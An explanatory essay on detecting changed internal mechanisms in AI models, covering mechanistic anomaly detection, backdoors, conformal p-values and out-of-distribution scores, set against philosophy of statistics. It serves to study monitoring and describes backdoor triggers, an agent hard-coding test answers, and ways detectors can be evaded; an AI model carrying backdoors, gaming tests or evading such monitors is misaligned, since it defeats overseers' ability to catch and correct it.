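# Detecting changed internal mechanisms in AI models without listing the alternative hypotheses

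## The same behavior from a different cause, and the explanations nobody has listed

An AI model can give the same acceptable output for different internal reasons. Often the difference is harmless, but sometimes the output is acceptable only by accident or only while some hidden condition holds, and then the reason matters more than the output. Researchers try to detect when the reason has changed without first naming the new one. Some use mechanistic anomaly detection to look for outputs that a model produced in an unusual way, or out-of-distribution detection to look for inputs unlike those used to train or test it. Others compare successive versions of a model, or search a model for troubling behavior that nobody specified in advance.

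*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, gives the standard illustration. An owner keeps a diamond in a vault under several cameras and has an AI system that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. Whenever the cameras showed the diamond in the past, it was there. In a new situation, the system again predicts that the cameras will show the diamond. That prediction will be correct if the diamond stays where it is, but also if a thief takes it and tampers with the cameras or leaves a fake in its place. Past tests cannot distinguish a system that tracks the diamond from one that tracks only its image, because the diamond and its image always appeared together in those tests.

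ARC's list of possible thefts ends with "or…", and the difficulty lies in the thefts it leaves out. ARC proposes to treat the diamond's presence as the normal reason for the picture, and to check whether each new prediction holds for that reason or for another. It hopes to make "reason" precise with a formal account of explanation. Even an atom-for-atom replica would count as a departure, since the picture would then stay the same because somebody had copied the diamond rather than because the diamond had stayed in place.

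Ordinary AI systems raise the same problem. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) describes two coding agents that each fix a faulty program so that it passes every test. One hard-codes answers for the failing cases, while the other finds and corrects the general fault. The first fix is likely to fail on a case outside the tests. A programmer can tell the two fixes apart by reading the code, but with a language model there may be nothing comparable to read. In one of ARC's examples, a model writes a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may lack the fact, or it may be portraying a character who lacks it, and the sentence in the story is the same either way.

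Telling such cases apart requires looking inside the model. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. These numbers are the network's activations for that input. The mechanism behind an output is the computation that produced it, and the activations are the trace it leaves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on such traces, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it.

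A large model produces too many activations to inspect one by one, so every method selects certain quantities to examine, called features. A feature can be the brightness of a pixel, the length of a prompt, a single activation or a summary of thousands of them. Single activations tend to make poor features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To find better features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope each direction stands for one recognizable thing. Sparse autoencoders build on decades of work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were applying them to models with billions of parameters.

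### Two kinds of change

"The mechanism has changed" can mean that an unchanged model handles a new input in a new way. It can also mean that a new version of a model works differently from the old one.

The clearest example of a new input setting off a different mechanism is a backdoor, a behavior that somebody implants in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, illustrate it with an image classifier that labels pictures "airplane" if they show an airplane or contain a checkerboard pattern. The classifier has the same parameters in both cases, but it arrives at the label through a different mechanism.

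New versions of a model usually come from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse certain requests or do better at some task. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the new version may use a different mechanism even on familiar inputs and still give the same answers as before.

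These situations call for different baselines, where a baseline is whatever counts as normal in a comparison. For a new input to an unchanged model, the usual baseline is a trusted set, meaning examples on which people believe the model behaves well and for the intended reason. For a new version, the obvious baseline is the old version. The wrong baseline can hide a problem. Suppose fine-tuning replaces a sound mechanism with an unsound one on all inputs, and an engineer then runs the old trusted examples through the new model to learn what its normal activations look like. Later inputs will match that baseline, because the unsound mechanism produced it. Comparing the new version with the old one, on the other hand, won't reveal a backdoor that both contain, however dangerous it is.

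A detector that screens inputs can also see the suspicious input, while an investigator who examines a model "at rest", in ARC's phrase, has to decide whether it contains a backdoor without ever seeing the trigger. ARC expects the investigator's task to be much harder. People who compare two versions of a model are often in the investigator's position, although they have the old version to help them.

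### Why elimination needs a complete list

When a behavior could have several causes, an investigator normally lists the possible explanations, finds evidence against all but one, and accepts the one that remains. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) applies the same approach to AI research, with a checklist on which researchers write down two to five other explanations that would fit the behavior they report, such as role-play, confusion or plain instruction-following. This is good practice, but elimination justifies accepting the remaining explanation only if the list included the true one.

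Bayes' rule shows where the missing explanations enter. Let H1, H2, …, Hn be the explanations that somebody has stated, no two of which can be true together, and let E be the evidence. Add one more hypothesis, Hc, according to which none of the stated explanations is true. The list is now complete by construction, and the probability of H1 in the light of E is

P(H1 | E) = P(E | H1) P(H1) / ( P(E | H1) P(H1) + … + P(E | Hn) P(Hn) + P(E | Hc) P(Hc) )

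P(H1) is the probability of H1 before we see the evidence E, and P(E | H1) is the probability of E if H1 is true. In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony called Hc the catch-all hypothesis.

The last product in the denominator is the problem. We can work out what the cameras should show if the diamond is in place, but not if all we assume is that "something else is going on". P(E | Hc) is an average over all the unlisted explanations, each weighted by its share of the catch-all's probability, and nobody can average over explanations that nobody has thought of. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, called the question "utterly intractable" because answering it would require predicting the future history of science.

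An example shows how much this number matters. Suppose the owner of the vault initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the diamond being in place (H1), 0.3 to someone having tampered with the cameras (H2), and 0.2 to something else having happened (Hc). An inspection then gives a result that is certain if H1 is true and impossible if H2 is true. If the result is also impossible under every unlisted explanation, the probability of H1 rises to 1. If it is certain under all of them, the probability of H1 rises only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. The owner can't tell from the inspection which figure is right, and a thousand more inspections won't help if their results would also be certain under the unlisted explanations.

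In general, as long as no evidence counts against the catch-all, Hc, the probability of H1 cannot rise above P(H1) / (P(H1) + P(Hc)). The philosopher Samuel Ruhmkorff concludes in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* that anyone who thinks there is probably an unlisted explanation at least as plausible as the best listed one should give Hc about as much probability as H1, and can then never be more than about one-half confident in H1.

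Statisticians had argued over the same point before Shimony gave it a name. In a discussion printed in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard: The "catch-all" factor* (2015) reproduces, Barnard objected that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, replied that one can always complete the list with "something else", and that this works if one can believe in good faith that something else is rather improbable. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given the hypothesis "something else". Dennis Lindley suggested reserving a probability ε for the unknown and stating every other probability on the condition that nothing new turns up. Barnard answered that ε might be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter had "emotional significance". Savage's condition is harder to accept for a large neural network than for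 a penny, because we have much less reason to believe that an unlisted explanation of the network's inner workings is improbable.

One can avoid the catch-all by comparing only two listed hypotheses. Dividing Bayes' rule for H1 by Bayes' rule for H2 cancels the denominators, which contain the catch-all. Salmon recommended this way of choosing between scientific theories. It is less useful to the owner of the vault, who may learn that an undisturbed diamond is a hundred times more probable than camera tampering and still not know whether either is likely. One can also compute the probability of H1 on the assumption that one of the listed hypotheses is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains why this is only an upper bound on the probability of H1 without that assumption. Evidence against every listed rival pushes the bound toward 1, but the probability without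 the assumption need not approach 1 too.

Cutting the list down to "H1" and "not H1" does not help either, although that list is logically complete. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* gives the example of the theory that the earth's rotation fully explains the apparent motion of the sun. If that theory is false, astronomers might or might not see the nearer stars shift over the course of a year, depending on how the heavens are arranged, so the denial alone has no definite consequences to test. "The diamond is gone" has the same problem, because the cameras could show either an empty stand or a diamond if it were true.

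### What scientists failed to think of

Much therefore depends on how probable the catch-all is. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford tried to settle this from history in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), and he summarizes the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Aristotle's mechanics gave way to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. Each time, the evidence available when people held the older theory also strongly supported the later ones, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford holds that this is typical of science and that present theories are probably in the same position. His argument relies on serious alternatives that later scientists came to accept, rather than on all-powerful deceivers and other inventions of philosophical skepticism.

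One of the main cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, which Stanford also discusses in a separate paper, *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Darwin supposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles, called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by division and collect in the reproductive cells, then pass to the offspring and direct its growth. The theory explained why children resemble their parents, how some animals regrow limbs, and why the traits of remote ancestors sometimes return. It held that the parent's body causes the likeness in the child's. It did not occur to Darwin that the two bodies might be alike because of a common cause, the hereditary material they share, as modern genetics holds. According to Novick and Scholl's *Presume It Not*, Darwin failed to see the strength of this alternative even when Francis Galton presented a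 theory of that type. Darwin called pangenesis "provisional" in print, but in a letter of 1868 he was sure that if it died then, it would come back one day under another name.

Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, grants for the sake of argument that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives, but denies that this shows how many alternatives there are. People who are bad at detecting tigers may still live in a place without tigers. Stanford's historical cases don't show how many there are either, because he drew them from theories that science has since discarded. Scientists seem to be better at comparing theories than at inventing them, so the replacement for a discarded theory will usually be one that nobody had thought of when the old theory was first accepted, whether unconceived alternatives are plentiful or scarce. If they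 are scarce, past failures even support present theories, since fewer ways of being wrong remain.

This is a good objection to Stanford, but it does little to reassure someone who has to trust a model. It weakens the argument that Hc has a high probability, but it doesn't show that the probability is low. Ruhmkorff concedes that people who believe the hypothesis left after elimination still need a reason to think that serious alternatives are unlikely. Their most hopeful argument is that a large scientific community, given enough time, may find what individuals miss. This argument is weaker for AI, where a developer may replace a model within months.

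Novick and Scholl show that two of Darwin's critics, George Henry Lewes and Federico Delpino, withheld belief in gemmules because the only thing in favor of these particles was how much they would explain. Both wanted separate evidence that the particles existed and could do what Darwin required of them. For a neural network, at least those with access to the model can get this kind of evidence, because they can measure its activations.

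### Describing the normal case instead

Mechanistic anomaly detection and related methods aim to describe a mechanism's normal operation well enough to flag any departure from it, whatever the cause. This may be possible even if nobody can list the ways the mechanism might go wrong. Keenan and colleagues require only that the detector flag that an unusual mechanism is at work, and leave identifying it to later study. In the vault example, one good account of the normal case, in which the cameras show the diamond because it is there, would be enough to flag a fake diamond, a doctored camera or a theft that nobody has imagined. In terms of Bayes' rule, the detector requires P(E | H1) but not P(E | Hc).

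This kind of alarm should depend on how the model arrived at its output, so an unusual input alone shouldn't trigger it. ARC points out that a model may process a strange input in the normal way, or an innocent input in an abnormal way.

In practice, a detector gives each case an anomaly score, which measures how far the case departs from the baseline, and flags the case if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases the false alarm rate, the share of normal cases the detector flags, while raising it increases the miss rate, the share of changed-mechanism cases it fails to flag. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC alone does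 not determine how many false alarms a given threshold would produce.

Computing an AUROC requires cases already known to be anomalous, which is one reason so many of the experiments use backdoors. Keenan and colleagues explain that researchers have no reliable way to obtain models that reason deceptively on their own, so they implant backdoors as a substitute. ARC values backdoors as a clear test, because two quite different mechanisms drive the output and anyone can check whether the detector distinguished them. But whoever plants a backdoor knows the alternative explanation in advance, and the detector's designer may know it too. ARC's harder version of the test partly addresses this by requiring the defender to commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor.

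Even a detector that passes the harder test measures only some features and compares them against one of many possible baselines. It will miss a theft that leaves those features unchanged. Whoever chose the features had some idea, stated or not, of what a theft would disturb, so the detector may still rely on the list of alternative explanations it was supposed to make unnecessary.

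## Testing a hypothesis without stating its rivals

A detector that compares a new case with a description of normal ones performs a significance test, a procedure the statistician Ronald Fisher popularized in the 1920s. The tester states one hypothesis, the null hypothesis, which here is that the case is normal, and doesn't have to say what would be true if it were false. The tester then picks a test statistic, a number that tends to grow as the data depart from what the null hypothesis predicts. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Fisher argued that if the p-value is small, either something very rare has happened or the null hypothesis is false.

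### Fisher against Neyman and Pearson

Fisher did not explain why a tester should use one statistic rather than another. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson tried to answer that question in 1933 by judging a test on two error rates. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, quote their rule that a good test rejects a true hypothesis no more than, say, once in a hundred times, and rejects it "sufficiently often when it is false". The first condition limits the false alarm rate and the second limits the miss rate. The null hypothesis alone determines the false alarm rate, but the miss rate depends on what is true when the null hypothesis is false. Neyman and Pearson therefore had the tester state an alternative hypothesis too. Among the tests with an acceptable false alarm rate, the best one has the most power, which is 1 minus the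 miss rate.

The vault example shows why they wanted an alternative. Suppose the diamond rests on a scale that, for reasons unrelated to theft, reads slightly light in 1 percent of hours and slightly heavy in another 1 percent. An alarm for light readings and an alarm for heavy readings would each have a false alarm rate of 1 percent, so the description of a normal hour gives no reason to prefer either. But a copy in ordinary glass weighs less than a diamond of the same size, and a copy in cubic zirconia weighs more, so the owner needs some idea of what thieves leave behind to choose between the alarms. An alarm for both readings would avoid the choice, but it would double the false alarms and still miss a copy of the right weight.

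In a letter to the statistician Chester Bliss, Fisher objected that the Neyman–Pearson method gives definite results only after one adds "hidden postulates" that nobody could justify without extensive experience. Senn (2014) reproduces the letter in *Fisher's alternative to the alternative* and takes these postulates to be the alternative hypotheses. A null hypothesis has consequences for infinitely many statistics, and Senn agrees that the tester must choose one of them. But choosing the most powerful statistic "gets you nowhere", because its power depends on an alternative hypothesis that the tester must get from somewhere.

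Both schools need some idea of what might be wrong before they can choose a test statistic. Even a "pure" significance test, with no explicit alternative, requires "some idea of the type of departure from the null hypothesis", in David Cox and David Hinkley's phrase, which Mayo and Spanos quote. People who build detectors for AI models tend to borrow from both schools. They set the alarm threshold from trusted cases alone, as Fisher would, but they often choose between anomaly scores by comparing their AUROC on planted backdoors, which makes the backdoor their alternative hypothesis. This fits the statistician Erich Lehmann's view, endorsed in *The philosophy behind hypothesis testing*, that the two approaches are in practice "complementary rather than contradictory".

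### The conformal p-value

Fisher's test requires the distribution of the statistic under the null hypothesis. One can calculate it for coin tosses, but nobody can write it down for an anomaly score computed from a neural network's activations. The conformal p-value uses a sample of trusted cases instead. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) applies it to detecting outliers, defined as any cases that do not come from the same distribution as the trusted cases. That definition covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of.

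The engineer first divides the trusted cases into two groups and uses one group to construct the anomaly score. The other group contains n cases that played no part in constructing it. The engineer scores these n cases, scores the new case in the same way, and computes

p = (1 + number of trusted scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The alarm sounds if p is at or below a chosen threshold α. (Bates and colleagues count the scores at least as low, because in their version low scores mark the strange cases.)

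The false alarm rate follows from one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the order of the n + 1 cases carries no information: any order is as probable as any other. This is true, for example, if all the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Now suppose the new case is normal and exchangeable with the n trusted ones, and that no two scores are equal. Rank all n + 1 scores from highest to lowest. The new case is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. If it has rank k, then k − 1 trusted scores are higher, so p = k / (n + 1). The p-value is therefore equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), and so on up to 1, and

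P(p ≤ α) ≤ α

because at most α(n + 1) of the n + 1 equally likely ranks give a p-value of α or less. Tied scores can only raise p, which makes alarms rarer.

With n = 999 trusted scores and α = 0.01, the alarm sounds if the new case's score is among the top ten of all 1,000 scores. At the cutoff, nine trusted scores are at least as high as the new one and p is 10/1,000 = 0.01; with a tenth, p would be 0.011 and the alarm wouldn't sound. A normal case has a 10 in 1,000 chance of reaching the top ten, so the false alarm rate is 1 percent. Calculating this rate requires no alternative hypothesis and no assumption about the network or the shape of the score's distribution.

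If the engineer had built the score from the same 999 cases, it would probably fit them better than new normal cases, which would then look strange by comparison. The 1 in the numerator counts the new case. Without the two 1s, a case that outscored all of 50 trusted cases would get a p-value of 0, even though about 2 percent of normal cases (one in 51) would score that high. With the 1s, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, so a threshold of 0.01 would never trigger an alarm, and a low false alarm rate therefore requires a large trusted set.

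The 1 percent is also an average over all the trusted sets the engineer might have collected, but in practice the engineer uses one set for every later case. For sets of 999 cases without ties, the actual false alarm rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, and in about one set out of twenty it is below 0.5 percent or above 1.7 percent. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that remain valid for all but a chosen small fraction of trusted sets, but sometimes have lower power. They also show that p-values computed from the same trusted set are correlated, which matters when combining them. For example, Fisher's method combines p-values to test whether a whole batch is free of outliers. If the batch is three times as large as the trusted set and both are large, this test wrongly reports outliers 20.5 percent of the time at a nominal error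 rate of 5 percent.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. If the anomaly score were a random number unrelated to the case, the p-value would still be valid, but the alarm would sound for only 1 percent of anomalous cases, the same rate as for normal ones, and miss the other 99 percent. A score that was always lower for anomalies than for normal cases would have the same guarantee and miss nearly all anomalies. Whether the detector catches anything depends on the score, and a theorem in statistics shows that any one test has substantial power against only a limited range of departures from the null hypothesis.

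The guarantee also fails if the inputs change for harmless reasons. Suppose all 999 trusted prompts are in English, but after release a fifth of the prompts are in Portuguese. The model handles these by its normal mechanism, but half of them score above the threshold because their words are unfamiliar. The false alarm rate is now 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108, almost eleven times the intended rate. If real anomalies are rare, they will be a tiny part of the alarms. The mathematics is still correct, because the guarantee assumes that new prompts are exchangeable with the trusted ones, and the Portuguese prompts are not. But the engineer wants to know whether the model is using its usual mechanism, and the test only checks whether a case resembles the trusted set.

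Statisticians call such a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, cites two extensions of conformal p-values that deal with it, one for single p-values and one for testing many cases at once. The usual remedy gives trusted cases more weight if their kind has become more common. This requires estimating how much more common each kind has become, and it can't help with Portuguese if the trusted set contains none. So an engineer who wants few false alarms has to anticipate the harmless changes, even if the test doesn't require a list of the harmful ones.

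### The likelihoodist objection

Some philosophers and statisticians object to the whole procedure, whatever the quality of the trusted set. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that an observation is never evidence against a hypothesis merely because the hypothesis makes it improbable. If a hypothesis entails that something will happen and it doesn't, the hypothesis is false, but Sober denies that this rule has a version for probabilities. The chance of drawing the seven of hearts from a normal deck is 1 in 52, but drawing it gives no reason to doubt the deck. A roulette wheel with a 1 in 38 chance of double zero should produce about 100 double zeros in 3,800 spins. Any particular sequence with exactly 100 has a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰, yet such a sequence is what one would expect from a sound wheel.

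The problem in these examples only partly applies to p-values, because a p-value is the probability of a whole range of results. The number of double zeros is ordinary, so a test based on that number wouldn't reject the hypothesis that the wheel is fair. Someone who suspected the croupier of producing double zeros at regular intervals would test their spacing instead, and the sequence might fail that test. The null hypothesis does not determine which of these two tests to use.

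Sober's other example, from the statistician Richard Royall, is harder to rebut. A valet fetches one of two urns. In the first, 2 percent of the balls are white, and in the second, 0.0001 percent are. A white ball is improbable from the first urn but 20,000 times less probable from the second, so drawing one is strong evidence that the valet brought the first. Sober concludes that evidence can only favor one hypothesis over another, and that it favors whichever makes the observation more probable. This second claim is the law of likelihood, and its defenders are called likelihoodists.

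The same thing could happen to a detector. If an attacker makes triggered inputs look ordinary, high anomaly scores may be rarer among them than among normal inputs, so an alarm would be evidence that the input was normal.

One can avoid the objection by not claiming that an alarm is evidence. Mayo and Spanos explain that Neyman regarded a test as a rule of "inductive behavior", justified by how rarely it leads to error over many uses. An alarm that only sends an output to a human reviewer needs no further justification, and the conformal guarantee limits the rate of false alarms. But one still needs an alternative hypothesis to know whether the rule catches enough anomalies, and the reviewer still has to decide what to believe about the output.

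### Rejecting a model before there is a better one

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2013) defends the stronger claim that evidence can count against a model "without recourse to a specific alternative". Gelman and Shalizi are statisticians who use Bayesian methods, but they don't think science consists of updating the probabilities of listed hypotheses. Such updating only moves belief among the hypotheses on the list, and if all of them are false, it tends to settle on the least bad one. Gelman and Shalizi don't think adding a catch-all hypothesis would fix this.

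One recommended approach is to check the model directly. An analyst fits it to the data, uses the fitted model to simulate many artificial data sets, and computes a test statistic for each. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose statistic exceeds that of the real data. This closely resembles the conformal calculation, with simulations in place of trusted cases.

Gelman and Shalizi give an example from a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in American state legislatures. Gelman and a colleague began with the usual model, in which redistricting shifts the bias by the same amount whatever it was before. When they plotted the data, they saw that the earlier bias predicted the later bias much better in states that had not redrawn their districts. Redistricting mainly pulled the bias toward zero, which the original model could not represent. They rejected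 that model before they thought of a replacement. Gelman and Shalizi also point to physics around 1900, when anomalies such as the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect had made it clear that Newtonian physics needed revision, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist.

These cases show that people can reasonably lose confidence in a theory before they have another, but they are weaker as an answer to Sober. Newtonian physics made a precise prediction of Mercury's orbit, so the observed discrepancy is close to an outright contradiction, which Sober accepts as grounds for rejecting a theory. In the redistricting study, a likelihoodist could say that the plot was convincing because anyone looking at it could see that lines with different slopes would fit better. An anomaly score computed from thousands of activations doesn't show what kind of alternative would fit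 better.

Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge limits to what a check can do. An analyst designs the statistic to be sensitive to particular errors that would undermine particular conclusions, so the analyst first needs some idea of the possible errors. Gelman and Shalizi also regard every model in social science as false, so enough data will always produce a rejection, and they want to learn how the model fails. A detector with enough trusted cases can likewise pick up differences too small to matter, but unlike a plot, its alarm does not show what kind of difference it has found.

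### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) criticizes the likelihoodist's comparisons in *Severe Testing*. Suppose we compare the hypothesis that 90 percent of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. A single white swan refutes the second hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the first is infinite. But we have hardly tested whether the figure is 90 percent. Even if only 30 percent of the swans we observed were white, the 90 percent hypothesis would still be favored over the all-black one. Mayo calls it a fallacy to accept a hypothesis because it is better supported than one rival when other rivals remain.

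It is also too easy to find a rival that fits the data. Barnard pointed out that there is always the hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did", which gives any observation a probability of 1. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) compares someone who constructs such a rival after seeing the data to a Texas sharpshooter who draws a target around the bullet holes. Even if a coin is fair, this person is certain to find a hypothesis that fits the tosses better than fairness does.

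Mayo judges a claim by how severely it has been tested. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced worse agreement if the claim were false. If a new case didn't differ from the trusted cases, an alarm with a 1 percent threshold would sound only once in a hundred times. So when the alarm sounds, the claim that the new case differs in some way has passed a fairly severe test. The alarm does not support any particular explanation of the difference. Mayo and Spanos make the same point about data that fail a check for being independent and identically distributed. The analyst may infer that something is wrong with the assumption, but not that the data have a particular kind of dependence.

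Royall's urn example shows that this reasoning still depends on an assumption about the alternative. A white ball would be rare if the valet had brought the 2 percent urn, but that doesn't make it evidence for the other urn. Mayo's account can avoid this mistake because it requires the data to agree with the claim, which Mayo and Spanos have taken to mean that the data are more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Checking this for the urns requires knowing what the other urn contains, and checking it for the claim that a model's mechanism has changed requires knowing whether changed mechanisms set off the alarm more often than the normal one does.

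A detector's silence is harder to interpret. It severely tests the claim that the mechanism is normal only if the detector would very probably have sounded for any other mechanism. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* gives the example of a lady who says she can tell how her tea was made and is right 60 times out of 100. If she were guessing, she would do this well only about 3 percent of the time, so the claim that she does better than guessing passes with a severity of 97 percent. To find how severely the same result tests the claim that she is guessing, we need the probability of that result if she is not guessing. That probability depends on how good she is, so the hypothesis that she is not guessing behaves much like the catch-all.

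The tea experiment avoids this problem because all the possibilities lie on one scale, the taster's true rate of success. A statistician can calculate which rates the result makes implausible. Mayo requires the hypotheses to cover every possibility within a statistical model of this kind, and says the model's assumptions need separate checks. Nobody has a comparable scale that covers every mechanism a neural network might use.

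## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection applies a significance test to a model's input. An engineer fits a description of familiar inputs, scores each new input against it, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold, which a conformal p-value can supply. This procedure can miss a changed mechanism because the score doesn't pick out the unfamiliar inputs, or because the mechanism changes on familiar ones.

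### Four scores

The simplest score comes from an image classifier's own output. For each of its K classes, the classifier computes a number called a logit, and it turns the logits f1, …, fK into probabilities:

pk = exp(fk) / ( exp(f1) + … + exp(fK) )

The maximum class probability is the largest probability that a classifier gives to any class. If a classifier of cats and dogs gives a picture a probability of 0.5 for each animal, the low maximum suggests that the picture may show neither.

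The energy score combines the same logits differently:

E = T log( exp(f1/T) + … + exp(fK/T) )

T is a positive constant, often 1, and a low E suggests an unfamiliar input. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same maximum class probability as logits of 12 and 10, 0.88, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. The energy E also depends on their overall size, so it is 2.13 for the first pair and 12.13 for the second.

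A third score, the density p(x), needs no classes. It is the probability per unit of volume around the input x, and a low value suggests that the input is unfamiliar. To estimate it, the engineer trains a generative model, which learns to produce new examples like the familiar ones. For text, engineers often use perplexity, which rises as a language model assigns lower probability to each successive piece of the text.

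The Mahalanobis distance needs only the mean μ of the familiar inputs' features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Suppose the two features are the length of a prompt and the length of the answer, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, with a correlation of 0.8. Then μ is (0, 0), Σ has 1s on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and the formula becomes

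d(x)² = (x1² − 1.6 x1x2 + x2²) / 0.36

A long prompt with a long answer, at (2, 2), has a distance of √(1.6/0.36), or about 2.1. A long prompt with a short answer, at (2, −2), has a distance of √(14.4/0.36), or about 6.3. The straight-line distance from the mean is about 2.8 for both, so it would not show that the second combination is unusual.

The choice of distance measure can make a large difference in practice. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, represented 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts as lists of numbers and measured how far each was from the average safe text. Straight-line distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944.

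### Why a high density need not mean a familiar input

A generative model can assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to its own training data, although density looks like the most principled of these scores and researchers recommended it for years. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They reported density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. The model averaged 3.386 on its training pictures, 3.464 on other CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.389 on the house numbers, so it assigned the house numbers the highest density of the three. Two other kinds of generative model did the same, and averaging five separately trained models didn't help. Images of a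 single uniform color had the highest density of all, at 0.589.

The explanation Nalisnick and colleagues offered is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The pixel values of the two collections have roughly the same mean, but those of SVHN vary less. In one dimension, the average log density of the new data exceeds that of the training data by approximately

½ c (σ²new − σ²training)

where c is the curvature of the log density at the shared mean. Near a peak c is negative, so data with a smaller variance get a higher density. As this predicts, fading the pictures toward gray raised their density.

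The region where density is highest may also contain almost none of the data. In a standard normal distribution with 1,024 dimensions, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about 32 units away from it. Ganguly and colleagues found this pattern in their safe texts, 90 percent of which fell in a hollow shell around the average. A text at the exact center would be very unusual despite having the highest density.

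Researchers have since proposed several other causes. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, blamed the single-peaked distribution from which many such models start, and reduced the problem on two pairs of collections by starting from several peaks. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most common if the new data are simpler than the training data. An identity from information theory shows why simplicity matters. If the new data have distribution q, then

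average of log p(x) over q = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

KL(q‖p) measures how badly p describes the new data, and H(q), their entropy, measures their variety. If the new data have little variety, their average density under p can be high even though p describes them badly.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, address why these models never generate the unfamiliar images to which they assign such high density. They argue that a region can have an enormous density but so little volume that its total probability is close to zero. They combine the density with an estimate of the number of directions in which the data vary near the input. Later the same year, *Resultant* (2024) still described the failure as unresolved.

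*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a better density model would not be enough. In one example, familiar inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs from the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. Using the exact density of the familiar inputs to flag numbers far from 0 in either direction gives an AUROC of 0.86, while flagging large numbers gives 0.92. But if the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2, flagging large numbers would give 0.08. Choosing the better rule therefore requires knowing which way the inputs will shift. The owner of the vault had the same problem when choosing between an alarm for light readings and one for heavy readings.

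The engineer wants to know how probable it is that an input is unfamiliar, which depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar). The numerator is the catch-all's term from Bayes' rule. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method for language models that replaces the numerator with the text's probability under a general pre-trained model, and compares this with its probability under a version fine-tuned on familiar text. Ganguly and colleagues object that this assumes the general model covers every anomaly.

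### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Scores based on a classifier have a different weakness. A classifier learns to tell its own classes apart, and its features may leave out everything else. Li and colleagues trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it distinguished with 95 percent accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

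Scores based on class probabilities do not separate doubt about the label from unfamiliarity. A classifier may split its probability between two classes when a familiar photograph contains two objects, and it may give one class a high probability when an unfamiliar photograph strongly resembles that class. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images. On average, scores of this type, including energy, missed more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar images. For a language model that classified whether one sentence follows from another, miss rates were above 90 percent on two unfamiliar collections of sentences.

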